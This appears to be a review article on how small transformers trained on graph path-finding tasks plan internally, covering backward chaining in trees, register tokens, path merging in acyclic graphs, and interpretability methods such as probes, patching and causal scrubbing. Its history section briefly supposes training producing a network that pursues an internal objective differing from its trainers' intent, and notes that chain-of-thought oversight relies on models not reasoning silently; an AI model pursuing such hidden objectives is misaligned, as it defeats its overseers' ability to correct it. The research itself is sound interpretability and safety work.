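# Internal planning in small transformers trained on graph path-finding

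## What does it mean for a network to plan, and why study the question on graphs?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have trained small transformers, mostly with fewer than ten million adjustable numbers, on an artificial task that uses graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with links, or edges, between them. Given a graph, a start node and a goal node, the network must output the path from start to goal. The researchers then examine the inside of the trained network to see how it picks each step. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

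Whether the first step of a path is right often depends entirely on what lies several steps ahead. A network that reliably chooses the right first step might work out the later steps internally before it outputs anything, or it might use a method that needs less computation. Most of the difficulty is in determining which of these the network does.

### One graph, one forward pass

Take a graph with seven nodes. Node 1 leads to 3, 3 leads to 7, and 7 leads to 4. Node 1 also leads to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 6. The start is 1 and the goal is 4, so the right first step is 3. To give this to a transformer, a researcher writes the edges as pairs in shuffled order, then the goal, then the start:

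7 4 · 1 5 · 2 6 · 1 3 · 5 2 · 3 7 · 4 · 1

The dots only make the example easier to read. The network receives fourteen tokens, the units a transformer reads and writes. The pairs make up the edge list, which is shuffled so that the order of the edges doesn't give away the answer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues used almost exactly this format in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024).

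The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector (128 numbers long in their case). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in that network. Each layer computes two things for each token and adds them to its vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the running vector, called the residual stream, so later layers can use earlier results. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, roughly a description of what to look for, and a key, a description of what it holds. Where a query and a key match well, attention copies information from the key's position to the query's position. A layer can have several of these mechanisms, called attention heads. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and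 to earlier positions. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* because the edges in their inputs come in random order.

In the example, a head in the first layer could copy "7" onto the "4" that follows it, so that this position holds the whole edge from 7 to 4. A head in the second layer, working at the last position, could find the edge that ends in the goal and copy 7 from it. A third head could find the edge that ends in 7 and copy 3. Working back from the goal in this way is called backward chaining. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible token and outputs the token with the highest score.

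A forward pass is one run of the network from input to a single predicted token, with no text written in between. It contains no loops, so a six-layer network gets six rounds of attention and then has to answer. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay on how one might find search inside a transformer, points out that if a computation needs the same subroutine at several depths, training also has to build it separately in each of those layers.

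The usual training objective is next-token prediction. Each training example is a graph followed by the correct path, and training adjusts the network's weights to make each correct token more probable given the correct tokens before it.

### Planning, writing things down, and shortcuts

A network plans internally when the forward pass that chooses the current step also computes facts about later steps and uses them to make the choice. In the example, the relevant fact could be that 3 leads to 7 and 7 to 4, or just that 4 is reachable from 3.

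The words about use matter because a transformer's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) follow entirely from its input, so in some form they always contain whatever the edge list determines about later steps. *Before the Choice* (2026), a methodological paper on language models, therefore asks how a model organises information it already has and whether it uses it. Other papers define planning differently. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies a looser test, measuring how much the computation before an output reveals about the tokens to come. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, by Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023), counts any iterative procedure for deciding which action to take toward a goal. That is narrower in one respect, because it excludes a network that works out facts about later steps all at once.

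A language model can instead reason in writing. It can output "4 comes from 7, 7 comes from 3" as text, read it back, and then answer. Each written token gets its own forward pass, so no single pass has to do more than one lookup. People can also read the text, and some hope to oversee AI systems that way. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) point out that this hope depends on models being unable to do the same reasoning without writing it. Saparov and colleagues note that, in the worst case, even a model that writes its path step by step must search inside the forward pass at each step to avoid a wrong turn.

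A network can also learn a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without solving the task in general. The simplest one here is to name any node that the start points to, which is right half the time. If the researcher accidentally built the data so that the goal was usually on the longer branch, always choosing that branch would work better. A network that did this would appear to plan until someone tested it with the goal on the shorter branch.

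### How far ahead

To say how much planning an example demands, Saparov and colleagues define its lookahead. Let P be the path from start to goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the other paths out of the start that share nothing else with P. Then the lookahead is

L = min( |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| )

where the bars mean length in steps. Both branches of the example are three steps long, so L = 3. Now delete the edges from 5 to 2 and from 2 to 6. The right path is as long as before, but the competing one stops at 5, and L drops to 1. A network that looks a single step past the start finds that 5 is neither the goal nor leads anywhere, and 3 wins by elimination. Hence the minimum: a long route is only hard to pick if some wrong route stays plausible for as long.

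Papers count lookahead in different ways, so a claim such as "three steps ahead" can mislead unless the reader knows what counts as a step. If both branches of the example are shortened to two nodes, the formula gives 2. Xu and colleagues, who measure depth as the number of nodes on a branch, exclude such graphs from their analysis because, in their view, these need no lookahead. The network can find the one edge that ends in the goal and return the node at its other end. The same symbol can also describe different graphs. G(5,5) has five branches of five nodes each in Xu and colleagues' paper, but five branches of four in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which includes the centre in the count. Work outside graphs uses other units. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that count in tokens for the language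 model GPT-2 and in plies, single moves by one player, for a chess network.

### The families of tasks

Trees are the easiest graphs to reason about because exactly one path leads from the root to any other node. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on 150,000 binary trees, in which a node has at most two children. Each tree had 16 nodes, with a leaf chosen as the goal.

In a directed acyclic graph, the edges run one way and never form a loop, but branches may rejoin, so several routes can lead to the goal. Saparov and colleagues worked mainly with these graphs, and in testing they counted any next node on a path to the goal as correct.

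A star graph has a centre, where the path starts, and several equally long branches, with the goal at the end of one of them. The seven-node example is a star with two branches. Xu and colleagues chose this design because all branches look alike from the centre, so neither their length nor the number of links at a node helps identify the one that leads to the goal. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether ordinary training can teach a transformer to find the path in these graphs.

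In undirected graphs, where edges run both ways, the goal need not have a unique node "before" it. The task is then to find the shortest path. Cohen et al., in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers on connected undirected graphs with up to ten nodes. Mazes on a square grid are similar, with corridors as edges.

All of these put a new graph in each prompt. Researchers can instead keep one graph fixed throughout training and give only the start and the goal at test time. The network then has to store the edges in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training may also have stored full or partial answers there, so a correct first step is weaker evidence of planning in the forward pass.

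### Why graphs

Graphs are useful partly because a short program can produce as many as training needs and compute the right answer for each. Saparov and colleagues generated new examples throughout training, 883 million for one comparison, and discarded any that matched the test set, so a network could not pass by memorising the test graphs.

The program also sets the difficulty, which takes care. When researchers generated graphs by placing edges at random, the lookahead was usually 1 or 2 and larger values were exponentially rarer, so a network could do well while hardly looking ahead. They therefore built a second, "balanced" distribution that spreads lookahead evenly and makes the obvious heuristics useless. With star graphs, researchers can set the number of branches and their length separately, which lets them tell whether a network has trouble with breadth or with depth.

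A less obvious reason to study planning on graphs is that finding a path is the same problem as finding a proof in a very simple logic. In an example from Saparov and colleagues, suppose we know that Alice is a mammal and want to prove that she can shiver. We have three rules: if she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver; and if she is a mammal, she has fur. Each statement about Alice is a node and each rule is an edge. The right first step is to conclude that Alice is warm-blooded. It is also true that she has fur, but that doesn't help prove that she can shiver. Saparov and colleagues argue that almost any logic contains rules of this form, so a system that cannot find paths cannot do harder reasoning. They also retrained their networks on such sentences instead of number pairs, with each word a token, and training went much the same way.

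Failure on graphs is more informative about reasoning in general than success is. A rule with two premises ("if A and B, then C") is not an edge between two nodes, so a network that finds paths perfectly may still have no way to handle it.

### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from a network's activations. For example, it might use the vector at the last position in a middle layer to predict whether node 7 is on the path. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a readable form. But the network may not use it, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the fact, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. NicholasKees and janus give an example from chess, where a probe that seems to detect "king safety" might be detecting how many pieces remain on the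 board. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should only suggest hypotheses for other methods to confirm. A failed probe doesn't show that the fact is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a way to intervene on a network. Run it on two inputs that differ in one respect, paste some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For the seven-node graph, the second input might have the same edges but goal 6, for which the right first step is 5. If pasting an activation from the goal-4 run into the goal-6 run changes the output to 3, that activation is sufficient to restore the goal-4 answer. Pasting in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two results can differ,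 because restoring one component does nothing if the network needs two together, and breaking one does nothing if another backs it up. Patching can only detect what differs between the inputs, so this pair can't show how the network stores the edges.

Patching also has subtler problems. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the usual score for a component mixes its own effect with its interactions with other components. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit, this hid some components and inflated the scores of others. Pasted activations can also be unlike any the network produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods, and showed that it can activate normally dormant pathways and so make a false account seem correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*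 (2026) describes disagreement over how often dormant pathways mislead researchers in practice.

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which this AI safety lab published in 2022, starts from a precise hypothesis, say that the third layer's head writes the node two edges above the goal into the last position. If so, its output should be interchangeable between any two graphs that have the same node two edges above the goal. The experimenter makes every swap that the hypothesis allows and measures how much performance survives:

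(scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss)

Loss here is the size of the prediction error. A result of 1 means the swaps did no harm, and 0 means the network does no better than guessing. On a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, one hypothesis kept 88% of performance and a more detailed version kept 72%, which suggests that some of the added detail was wrong. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation can score well even if it omits something important. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote that probably nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that was not a toy. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked decently on toy networks. That exchange is a fair reason to start with tiny networks on graphs, where a complete explanation is at least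 conceivable.

### Where the work came from

The original motive was AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, considered whether training might produce a network that searches for plans scoring well on an internal objective, and whether that objective might differ from the one its trainers intended. In late 2022 nobody knew what such a search would look like inside a transformer. NicholasKees and janus saw reasons to expect transformers to search, mainly that a procedure for finding good moves can be far more compact than a memorised table of them. They also had doubts, because a forward pass allows few sequential steps. They suggested, among other things, training transformers on problems that seem to call for search, such as mazes and chess, and examining their internals.

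Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained two networks on small grid mazes. The smaller one had seen only mazes without forks. On mazes with forks it reached the target 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% of its paths avoided crossing walls. The larger network produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of forking mazes, and probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from its activations at a single token, as early as the second layer. This is good evidence that the network has an internal map, but it doesn't show how the network uses the map to find a route. The researchers left the interventions that might have shown this for future work.

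Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues had studied route-finding directly in a report for a 2023 hackathon. They trained six-layer transformers on 16-node trees and on graphs where every node can reach every other. In both, the first layer's attention copied the goal to the positions where the network outputs its path, and the next layers attended to edges one step, then two steps, back from the goal. Patching in a different goal before the first layer changed the output sharply. The same patch at the goal's position after the first layer did almost nothing, which is consistent with attention having already copied the goal elsewhere. They said they could not explain the top two layers. Sheshadri and Levoso then joined Brinkmann for the fuller analysis of the tree network that appeared in February 2024.

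## How does a small transformer find its way through a tree?

Brinkmann and colleagues set out to explain a single trained network from input to output. Their six-layer network had to output the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to one of its leaves, the nodes with no children. It had one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights, and each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees outside the training data. The training trees were a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so memorising them could not have produced that score.

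A path through a tree is easier to find from the goal than from the root. Every node has at most one parent, so a network that starts at the goal never has to choose, while one that starts at the root meets nodes with two children and has to find out which child leads to the goal. Xu and colleagues make the same comparison for star graphs, where a forward search has to follow all the branches in parallel, but tracing back from a leaf follows a single line, one step per edge. The network that Brinkmann's group trained works backwards.

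### Climbing from the goal

Here is an invented tree of the same size, with 8 as its root:

```
8
├─ 3
│  ├─ 14
│  │  ├─ 6 ─ 1 ─ 10 ─ 4 ─ 2
│  │  └─ 11
│  └─ 15
└─ 12
   ├─ 5
   │  ├─ 0 ─ 9
   │  └─ 13
   └─ 7
```

If the goal is 9, one possible prompt is:

4 2 , 10 4 , 1 10 , 6 1 , 0 9 , 14 6 , 14 11 , 5 0 , 5 13 , 3 14 , 3 15 , 12 5 , 12 7 , 8 3 , 8 12 | 9 : 8

In each pair, the first node is the edge's source and the second is its target. The punctuation marks are tokens too. The path runs 8, 12, 5, 0, 9, so the network should output 12. In this section, distance means the number of edges from the current node to the goal, which is four here.

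The head in layer 1 performs two preparatory steps. At the target of each edge, it copies in the source from the previous position, so in the pair "0 9", the position of 9 then holds both nodes. At the last position, where the token is 8, it copies in the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with probes trained on 8,000 examples and tested on 8,000 others. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and a perfect score is 1. From the activations at an edge's target, a probe could recover the whole edge with an F1 of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the source, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because the source comes before the target and cannot attend to it. The score for reading the goal from the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

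The climb starts in layer 2, where the head at the last position attends to the position that holds the edge from 0 to 9 and copies 0. Brinkmann's group call this kind of head a deduction head. It does the reverse of an induction head, which researchers had already found in language models. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. A deduction head starts from B and returns A, which in a tree means going up one level.

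Layer 3 does the same with 0 and copies 5. Layer 4 copies 12, and layer 5 copies 8, which is the current node. Layer 6 has no edges left to climb, and on four-edge paths its head did not behave as a deduction head. The last position now holds the whole path, and the correct output is 12, the node just below 8.

Layer 1 does the preparation, so a network with L layers can climb at most L−1 edges this way, or five in this network. The network finishes the first climb before it outputs anything, and finds the last step of the path first. After it outputs 12, the next forward pass climbs from 9 again, this time covering only three edges.

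Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing to test the hypothesis that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal into the last position. Under this hypothesis, layer 3's output in the example can be swapped for its output on any tree in which 5 is two edges above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance under these swaps. This is better evidence than the probes, because it shows that the rest of the network uses each head's output as the hypothesis predicts.

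On longer paths, swaps in the first four layers still did little harm, but swaps in layers 5 and 6 made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. The two heads in those layers must do something else when the goal is far away.

The group also looked for the mechanism in the weights and confirmed it for the heads in layers 1 and 2. After that, the feed-forward parts mix the heads' outputs so much that the group considered the same analysis intractable, so the evidence for layers 3 to 6 comes mainly from the scrubbing.

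### Goals more than five edges away

If the goal is 2 instead, the path is 8, 3, 14, 6, 1, 10, 4, 2, which has seven edges. Five climbs from 2 reach 4, 10, 1, 6 and 14, stopping one edge below 3, the node the network needs to output.

The network does the rest of the search at other positions in the prompt. Some positions, such as the commas, hold nothing the task still needs. The same is true of the sources of edges once layer 1 has copied them to the targets. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens, because the network uses them as working memory. In layer 1, a register token copies in a node from the edge list, and that node serves as a subgoal. In the following layers, the deduction heads climb from that subgoal just as they climb from the real goal at the last position. This needs no extra layers, because an attention head operates at every position at once.

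Suppose the register token after the last edge, the vertical bar, takes node 1 as its subgoal. The two goals then play out as follows:

| Layer | Last position, goal 9 | Last position, goal 2 | Register token, subgoal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copies 9 | copies 2 | copies 1 |
| 2 | adds 0 | adds 4 | adds 6 |
| 3 | adds 5 | adds 10 | adds 14 |
| 4 | adds 12 | adds 1 | adds 3 |
| 5 and 6 | adds 8, the current node | takes 6, 14 and 3 from the register token | |

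After layer 4, the last position holds the path from node 2 up to node 1, and the register token holds the path from node 1 up to node 3, so the two paths overlap at node 1. In the last two layers, the last position copies the register token's path and moves up several edges at once, reaching node 3, a child of the current node. Here the model uses this step, called path merging, only at the end, when climbing one edge at a time doesn't reach far enough.

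The choice of subgoal doesn't depend on the goal, which comes later in the prompt. Across 1,000 trees, each register token usually used the same node as its subgoal. The token at position 36, for example, mostly used node 6. The layer 1 weights explain this pattern, because the layer's head matches each register position to a particular source token. A register token switches to another node only if its usual one is a leaf, and so never appears as a source, or has not yet appeared in the list.

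Much of this work must be wasted, because many subgoals lie on branches that don't lead to the goal. It probably still helps because the trees are so small. A path of seven edges includes 8 of the 16 nodes, and a path of eleven edges includes 12, so a randomly chosen node has a good chance of being on any path long enough to need this method. In a tree with a thousand nodes, the same method would seldom help with a path of seven edges.

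Two experiments support this part of the account. In one, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to read the whole partial path from a register token after layer 4, with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. They inferred the expected path from the network's attention, which was concentrated enough to show which node each head was copying. The activations therefore contain the partial paths, but a probe cannot show whether the network uses them.

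The other experiment used activation patching. It replaced the activations at the register tokens after layer 4 with activations from a different tree, and measured the effect at nodes with more than one child, where the network has to choose. In ten runs of 1,000 examples each, the replacement made no difference at distances of up to four edges, very little at five, and a significant difference beyond five.

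This pattern would be expected if the register tokens matter only when the climb from the goal does not go far enough. But patching replaced everything stored at those positions, so the result does not show how the last position selects the partial path that overlaps with its own. The group also found that the network's choices on long paths did not depend on the register tokens alone.

### A rule that ignores the goal

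Suppose the network has output 3 and must choose between 14 and 15. The goal, 2, is still six edges away, but the network doesn't need to find it. Because 15 is a leaf and not the goal, the path must go through 14.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the heads in layers 5 and 6 roughly apply a rule that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. At the last position, both heads attend to the target of every edge except those leaving the current node. For each edge they attend to, they raise the output score of its source and lower the score of its target. Nodes already on the path also lose some of their score.

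At node 3, the heads skip the edges to 14 and 15, so neither node's score falls. The edges from 14 to 6 and 11 each raise the score of 14. No edge starts at 15, so its score stays the same. The scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree only fall. Most of the remaining nodes are the source of one edge and the target of another, so their scores rise about as much as they fall. Node 14 therefore scores higher than 15, wherever the goal is.

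Probes show that information about the current node's children becomes available at the last position in layers 5 and 6. Probes for identifying the children had an F1 score of 0 out of 100 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. Probes for whether those children were leaves scored 0, 49.71 and 95.76 after the same layers.

The leaf rule does not help at the root, because 3 and 12 both have children. For goal 2, the first step therefore needs the register tokens, the second can rely on the leaf rule, and from 14 onwards the goal is close enough to reach by climbing. The rule also suits long paths surprisingly well. A path of 13 edges leaves only two nodes for side branches, so the network rarely has to choose between children, and when it does, the wrong one is often a leaf. Brinkmann's group describe the rule as a fallback that lets the network make informed guesses, and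 it works alongside real lookahead in the same network.

They then repeated the causal scrubbing without swapping what the heads in layers 5 and 6 take from edge targets and register tokens. This time, the network kept most of its performance at all path lengths, which suggests that those two sources caused the trouble in the first run. But the second run only weakly tests the leaf rule and path merging, because both were exempt from the swaps. Any other computation that used the same positions would also have passed.

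### What the account leaves out

The largest gap is how the network merges paths. Brinkmann and colleagues show that partial paths exist and that the register tokens matter on long paths, but they don't identify the circuit that joins the partial paths. A smaller gap is how the climb ends. They say the network detects when it has reached the current node, since layer 6 stops climbing on short paths, but they don't explain how it does this or how it then selects the node just below.

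Although the network trained on shuffled edge lists, the group analysed it only on lists in backward order, from the deepest edges to those at the root. The worked example uses the same order. This should make little difference to the climb at the last position, which can attend to the whole list. It could matter more for register tokens, because each can use only the edges before it. In the examples that the group drew, the register tokens that mattered were between positions 36 and 45 of a 48-token prompt, where most of the list is already available. They found these tokens by blocking the last position from attending to them in the final two layers. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms, with some differences, such as a different set of register tokens.

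The input format also gave the network some help. Each node had two tokens, one for when it was the source of an edge and another for when it was the target, so the network didn't have to compute which end of an edge a token represented.

Finally, this account describes only one trained network. Brinkmann's group cite earlier work on another task, where small changes in training settings led networks to learn quite different algorithms. They also suggest that transformers may tend to use highly parallel methods for search and planning in general. The register tokens are consistent with that idea, but a single network trained on 16-node trees is limited evidence for it.

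### Repeating the experiment

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code, data and six-layer design. Their network got 99.9% of paths entirely right after about 50 passes through the training data, and they report that their results confirmed the earlier findings. They also dropped the separate source and target tokens, which were unnecessary because a network can tell a node's role from its place in the pair. This removes one of the doubts about the original experiment. The original released code scored individual tokens, although the 2024 paper describes a score for whole paths. Maltoni and Ferrara corrected this, so their result holds under the stricter measure.

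The training trees had a flaw. The code built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so any parent off the path had a lower number than its child. An edge from 14 to 6 could therefore occur only if 14 was on the path to the goal, and a network could learn to use that clue without tracing the path.

Maltoni and Ferrara show that networks do use the flaw when they can. They trained the same kind of network to answer only whether the goal was reachable from the root, with a single yes or no. It was right 80 to 90% of the time on the flawed trees and 50 to 60% of the time on trees without the flaw, which is hardly better than guessing.

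They say the flaw does not invalidate the 2024 findings. That seems right for the climb, because the scrubbing result depends on which node is a given number of edges above the goal, and the numbering clue doesn't provide that. It is less certain for long paths, because the original tests were not designed to detect such a clue, and it could be one of the other influences that Brinkmann's group noticed on those paths. The replication does not quite settle this, because its main text says the flaw was removed before training, while an appendix says the same experiment used the original file of trees.

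The replication also shows how the network learns the algorithm. Early in training, it was much better at predicting nodes close to the goal than nodes close to the root, and it solved short paths before long ones. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the full path works as a kind of curriculum. Unlike a yes or no answer, the path includes easy versions of the problem in its last nodes, and what the network learns from them carries over to the harder first nodes.

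To test what the layers are for, they also trained a network with two attention layers and no feed-forward parts. It reached only 54% accuracy when it had to write the path from root to leaf. When it could write the path from leaf to root, it reached 99.7% after two passes through the data, because each new node then takes only one lookup. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can teach even a one-layer transformer to solve unseen trees if it first writes out the path from goal to root and then reverses it. The six-layer network needs its depth because it has to output the path in the opposite order from the one in which it finds it.

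Other networks of similar size have learned different methods. Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer network on directed acyclic graphs and let it attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It merged paths at every node instead of climbing from the goal. Cohen et al. contrast Brinkmann's layer-by-layer climb with their own two-layer networks, which pick the next node by comparing distances between learned representations. Backward chaining is especially well suited to trees, where each node has a single parent to climb to.

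## How do transformers search graphs that are not trees?

In a directed acyclic graph, a node can have several parents, so tracing edges backward from the goal may not lead to the start. Suppose the edges run from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 5 to 3 and 3 to 4, and the network must find the first step from 1 to 4. Node 4 has two parents, 2 and 3, but only 2 leads back to 1. A network that copied one parent per layer might pick 3 and end up at 5. In larger graphs, the number of possible ancestors can grow with every step back.

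Saparov and colleagues (December 2024; ICLR 2025) trained transformers on graphs that are not trees and extracted a different algorithm from them. For all nodes at once, the network builds a reachable set, meaning the nodes that some path from that node leads to. Each layer joins sets that overlap. This is path merging, which the tree network used only in its last two layers.

### Eight edges in four layers

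For example, a graph might be a chain of nine nodes, 1 → 2 → … → 9, with the start at 1 and the goal at 9. Before layer 1, each node's position holds only that node. In layer 1, attention copies in the next node, so the position of 1 now holds {1, 2} and the position of 2 holds {2, 3}.

In layer 2, the head at the position of 1 attends to the position of 2, the farthest node in its set, and copies the set stored there. The position of 1 then holds {1, 2, 3}. The other positions do the same, so the position of 3 now holds {3, 4, 5}. In layer 3, the position of 1 copies from the position of 3 and gains two nodes. In layer 4, it copies from the position of 5 and gains four.

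| | Position of 1 | Position of 3 | Position of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| After layer 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 |
| After layer 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 9 |
| After layer 4 | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 5 to 9 |

If every merge is as large as possible, the set at a position covers 2^(ℓ−1) edges after layer ℓ. The reach doubles with each layer because the head copies a set that has grown as much as the one already at the position. Climbing this chain one edge per layer would take nine layers, including the one that prepares the edges.

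Each position's set can also hold the nodes that lead to it, rather than the nodes reachable from it. The network has to pick a child of the start that leads to the goal. Finding that the goal is reachable from the start doesn't help, because the researchers discard graphs in which no path exists. If the goal's position holds all the goal's ancestors, any child of the start among them is a right answer. If each position holds the nodes reachable from it, the network has to check which child's set contains the goal.

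Saparov and colleagues describe how the sets grow in much more detail than how the network makes this final choice. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) constructed a transformer by hand to show one way a network could make that choice. Each edge's position stores a list of the nodes reachable from the edge's source and a list of those reachable from its target. The first layer prepares the edges, the second fills in the immediate neighbours, and each further layer except the last doubles the distance the lists cover. The last layer looks for a child of the current node whose list contains the goal.

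They proved that a network of this kind with k layers, where k is at least 3, can detect a goal up to 1 + 2^(k−3) edges away, which is 9 edges for six layers. Trained networks can do better than this guarantee. Two of the six-layer networks that Saparov and colleagues trained were right on at least 97% of graphs with a goal 20 edges away. The construction shows that a transformer can hold reachable sets for all nodes at once and use them to choose a step. It needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so that each set has room for every node that might be in it.

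### The network and its training data

Saparov and colleagues used the GPT-2 architecture with six layers and one attention head per layer. The input held up to 128 tokens, enough for graphs of up to 41 nodes, and the network had to output only the next node.

Two design choices set these networks apart from ordinary language models. First, each position can attend to the whole input, so a node's set can also grow from edges that come later in the list. Second, the input vector has a separate slot for every possible node and every possible position, with a 1 in the slots that apply and 0 elsewhere (a "one-hot" encoding). GPT-2 instead adds token and position information together. Keeping them separate makes the network easier to interpret, since a researcher can change what a token is without changing where it is.

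The training data made a large difference. The group wrote three programs for generating graphs. The "naive" program puts the nodes in a row, gives each one between one and four parents from the nodes to its left, most often one, and picks the start and goal at random. Lookaheads above 6 almost never occur in these graphs. The "star" program generates star graphs whose branches vary in number and length.

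The "balanced" program builds each graph around a chosen lookahead L. It makes a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then attaches one or more competing branches to the start, each L or L+1 edges long. The network can't rule out any of these branches by looking only a few steps ahead. But if the program stopped there, the start would have no incoming edges and every other node would have exactly one. A network could use such regularities instead of searching.

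The program therefore adds a chain of random length that leads into the start, followed by extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. It tends to attach these to nodes that already have many links, which produces a few heavily connected nodes. It then shuffles the node numbers so that they are unrelated to the graph's structure, which would have removed the numbering clue that Maltoni and Ferrara found in the tree data.

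The group trained one network on each kind of graph and a fourth on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. The table gives the percentage of new graphs on which each network chose a correct next node. The last five columns give results for balanced graphs with the given lookahead.

| Trained on | Naive | Star | 4 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
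| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on naive graphs got 99% of them right, but its accuracy was only 26% at lookahead 5. Testing it only on naive graphs would have missed this failure. Its accuracy rose to about 50% at longer lookaheads, probably because guessing became easier rather than because it searched better. A 41-node graph has room for only two branches of 14 or more edges, so a random choice between them would be right about half the time.

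By contrast, the network trained on star graphs handled long lookaheads in balanced graphs well but was right on only 65% of naive graphs. In a star graph, every node outside the centre has one parent and at most one child, so its training data contained no branches that split again or rejoin. Only the network trained on balanced graphs with the full range of lookaheads did well on everything.

This sensitivity to training data also appears with other graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that simplified one-layer transformers learned a general method only when the training graphs were the right size. The networks began to rely on a heuristic if some graphs were too large for one layer to solve, and generalised less well if all of them were well within what one layer can handle. The balanced program is only a partial remedy. Saparov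 and colleagues found that training on it failed more often as the graphs got larger, and that bigger networks did not help.

### Rebuilding the computation

Brinkmann and colleagues hypothesized what each head does and then tested it. Saparov and colleagues wanted a method that did not require guessing the algorithm first. Their method works on one input at a time and reconstructs the chain of copying operations that led to the answer. They call the result a computation graph.

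The analysis starts with an ordinary forward pass and records the score of the network's answer. It then measures how strongly the last position in the last layer attends to each other position. It sets one of these attention weights to zero, recomputes the score, and marks the weight as important if the score falls by more than 0.4. It also tests the reverse, raising the weight to the largest value in its row, because in some layers a position attended strongly to every token except one, and the exception carried the information.

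Next they change each attention weight in the earlier layers in the same two ways. A weight counts as important if changing it lowers the answer's score enough or noticeably shifts one of the important weights in the last layer.

This gives a list of the copying operations that matter but doesn't show why they happen. Suppose that in layer 3 the position of node 1 copies from the position of node 3, as in the chain above. To find out why, the researchers replace node 3 in the input with a number that doesn't occur in the graph and run the network again, holding all earlier attention patterns fixed. Then they check how well the query at one position still matches the key at the other. If the replacement changes the query at the position of node 1 so much that it no longer matches, that position must already hold information about node 3, and the head must be using it. They repeat this for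 every node, and for every position by blanking out its position slot. This gives a list of the facts that the query and key depend on in each copying operation.

The last stage combines the operations layer by layer, starting with layer 1. Before layer 1, each position is known to contain only its own token and its place in the sequence. An operation in layer 1 counts as explained if it depends only on facts already known to be at the two positions involved. If so, the position that receives the copy is treated as containing the facts from both positions. The same rule applies in each later layer. Finally, the researchers discard every operation that has no route to the output.

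This last stage records what the operations depend on, which is stricter than recording where attention is high. A head might copy from node 3 for an unrelated reason, such as the token's position, and the method can tell these cases apart. The method is practical only for very small networks, because the number of forward passes grows with the number of layers, the square of the input length, and the number of features to change. A six-layer network with 128 tokens has about 98,000 attention weights for each input, before counting the features to change.

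### How often the merging shows up

Extracting the computation graphs doesn't require assuming an algorithm, but the next step tests for a particular one, path merging. Saparov and colleagues sorted the operations in each graph into merges of reachable sets and copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal, and discarded the rest. In a merge, the head could either find a position whose set shares a node with its own, or use positions in the edge list to find a node one step beyond its set. They counted an input as explained by path merging if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token to the last position.

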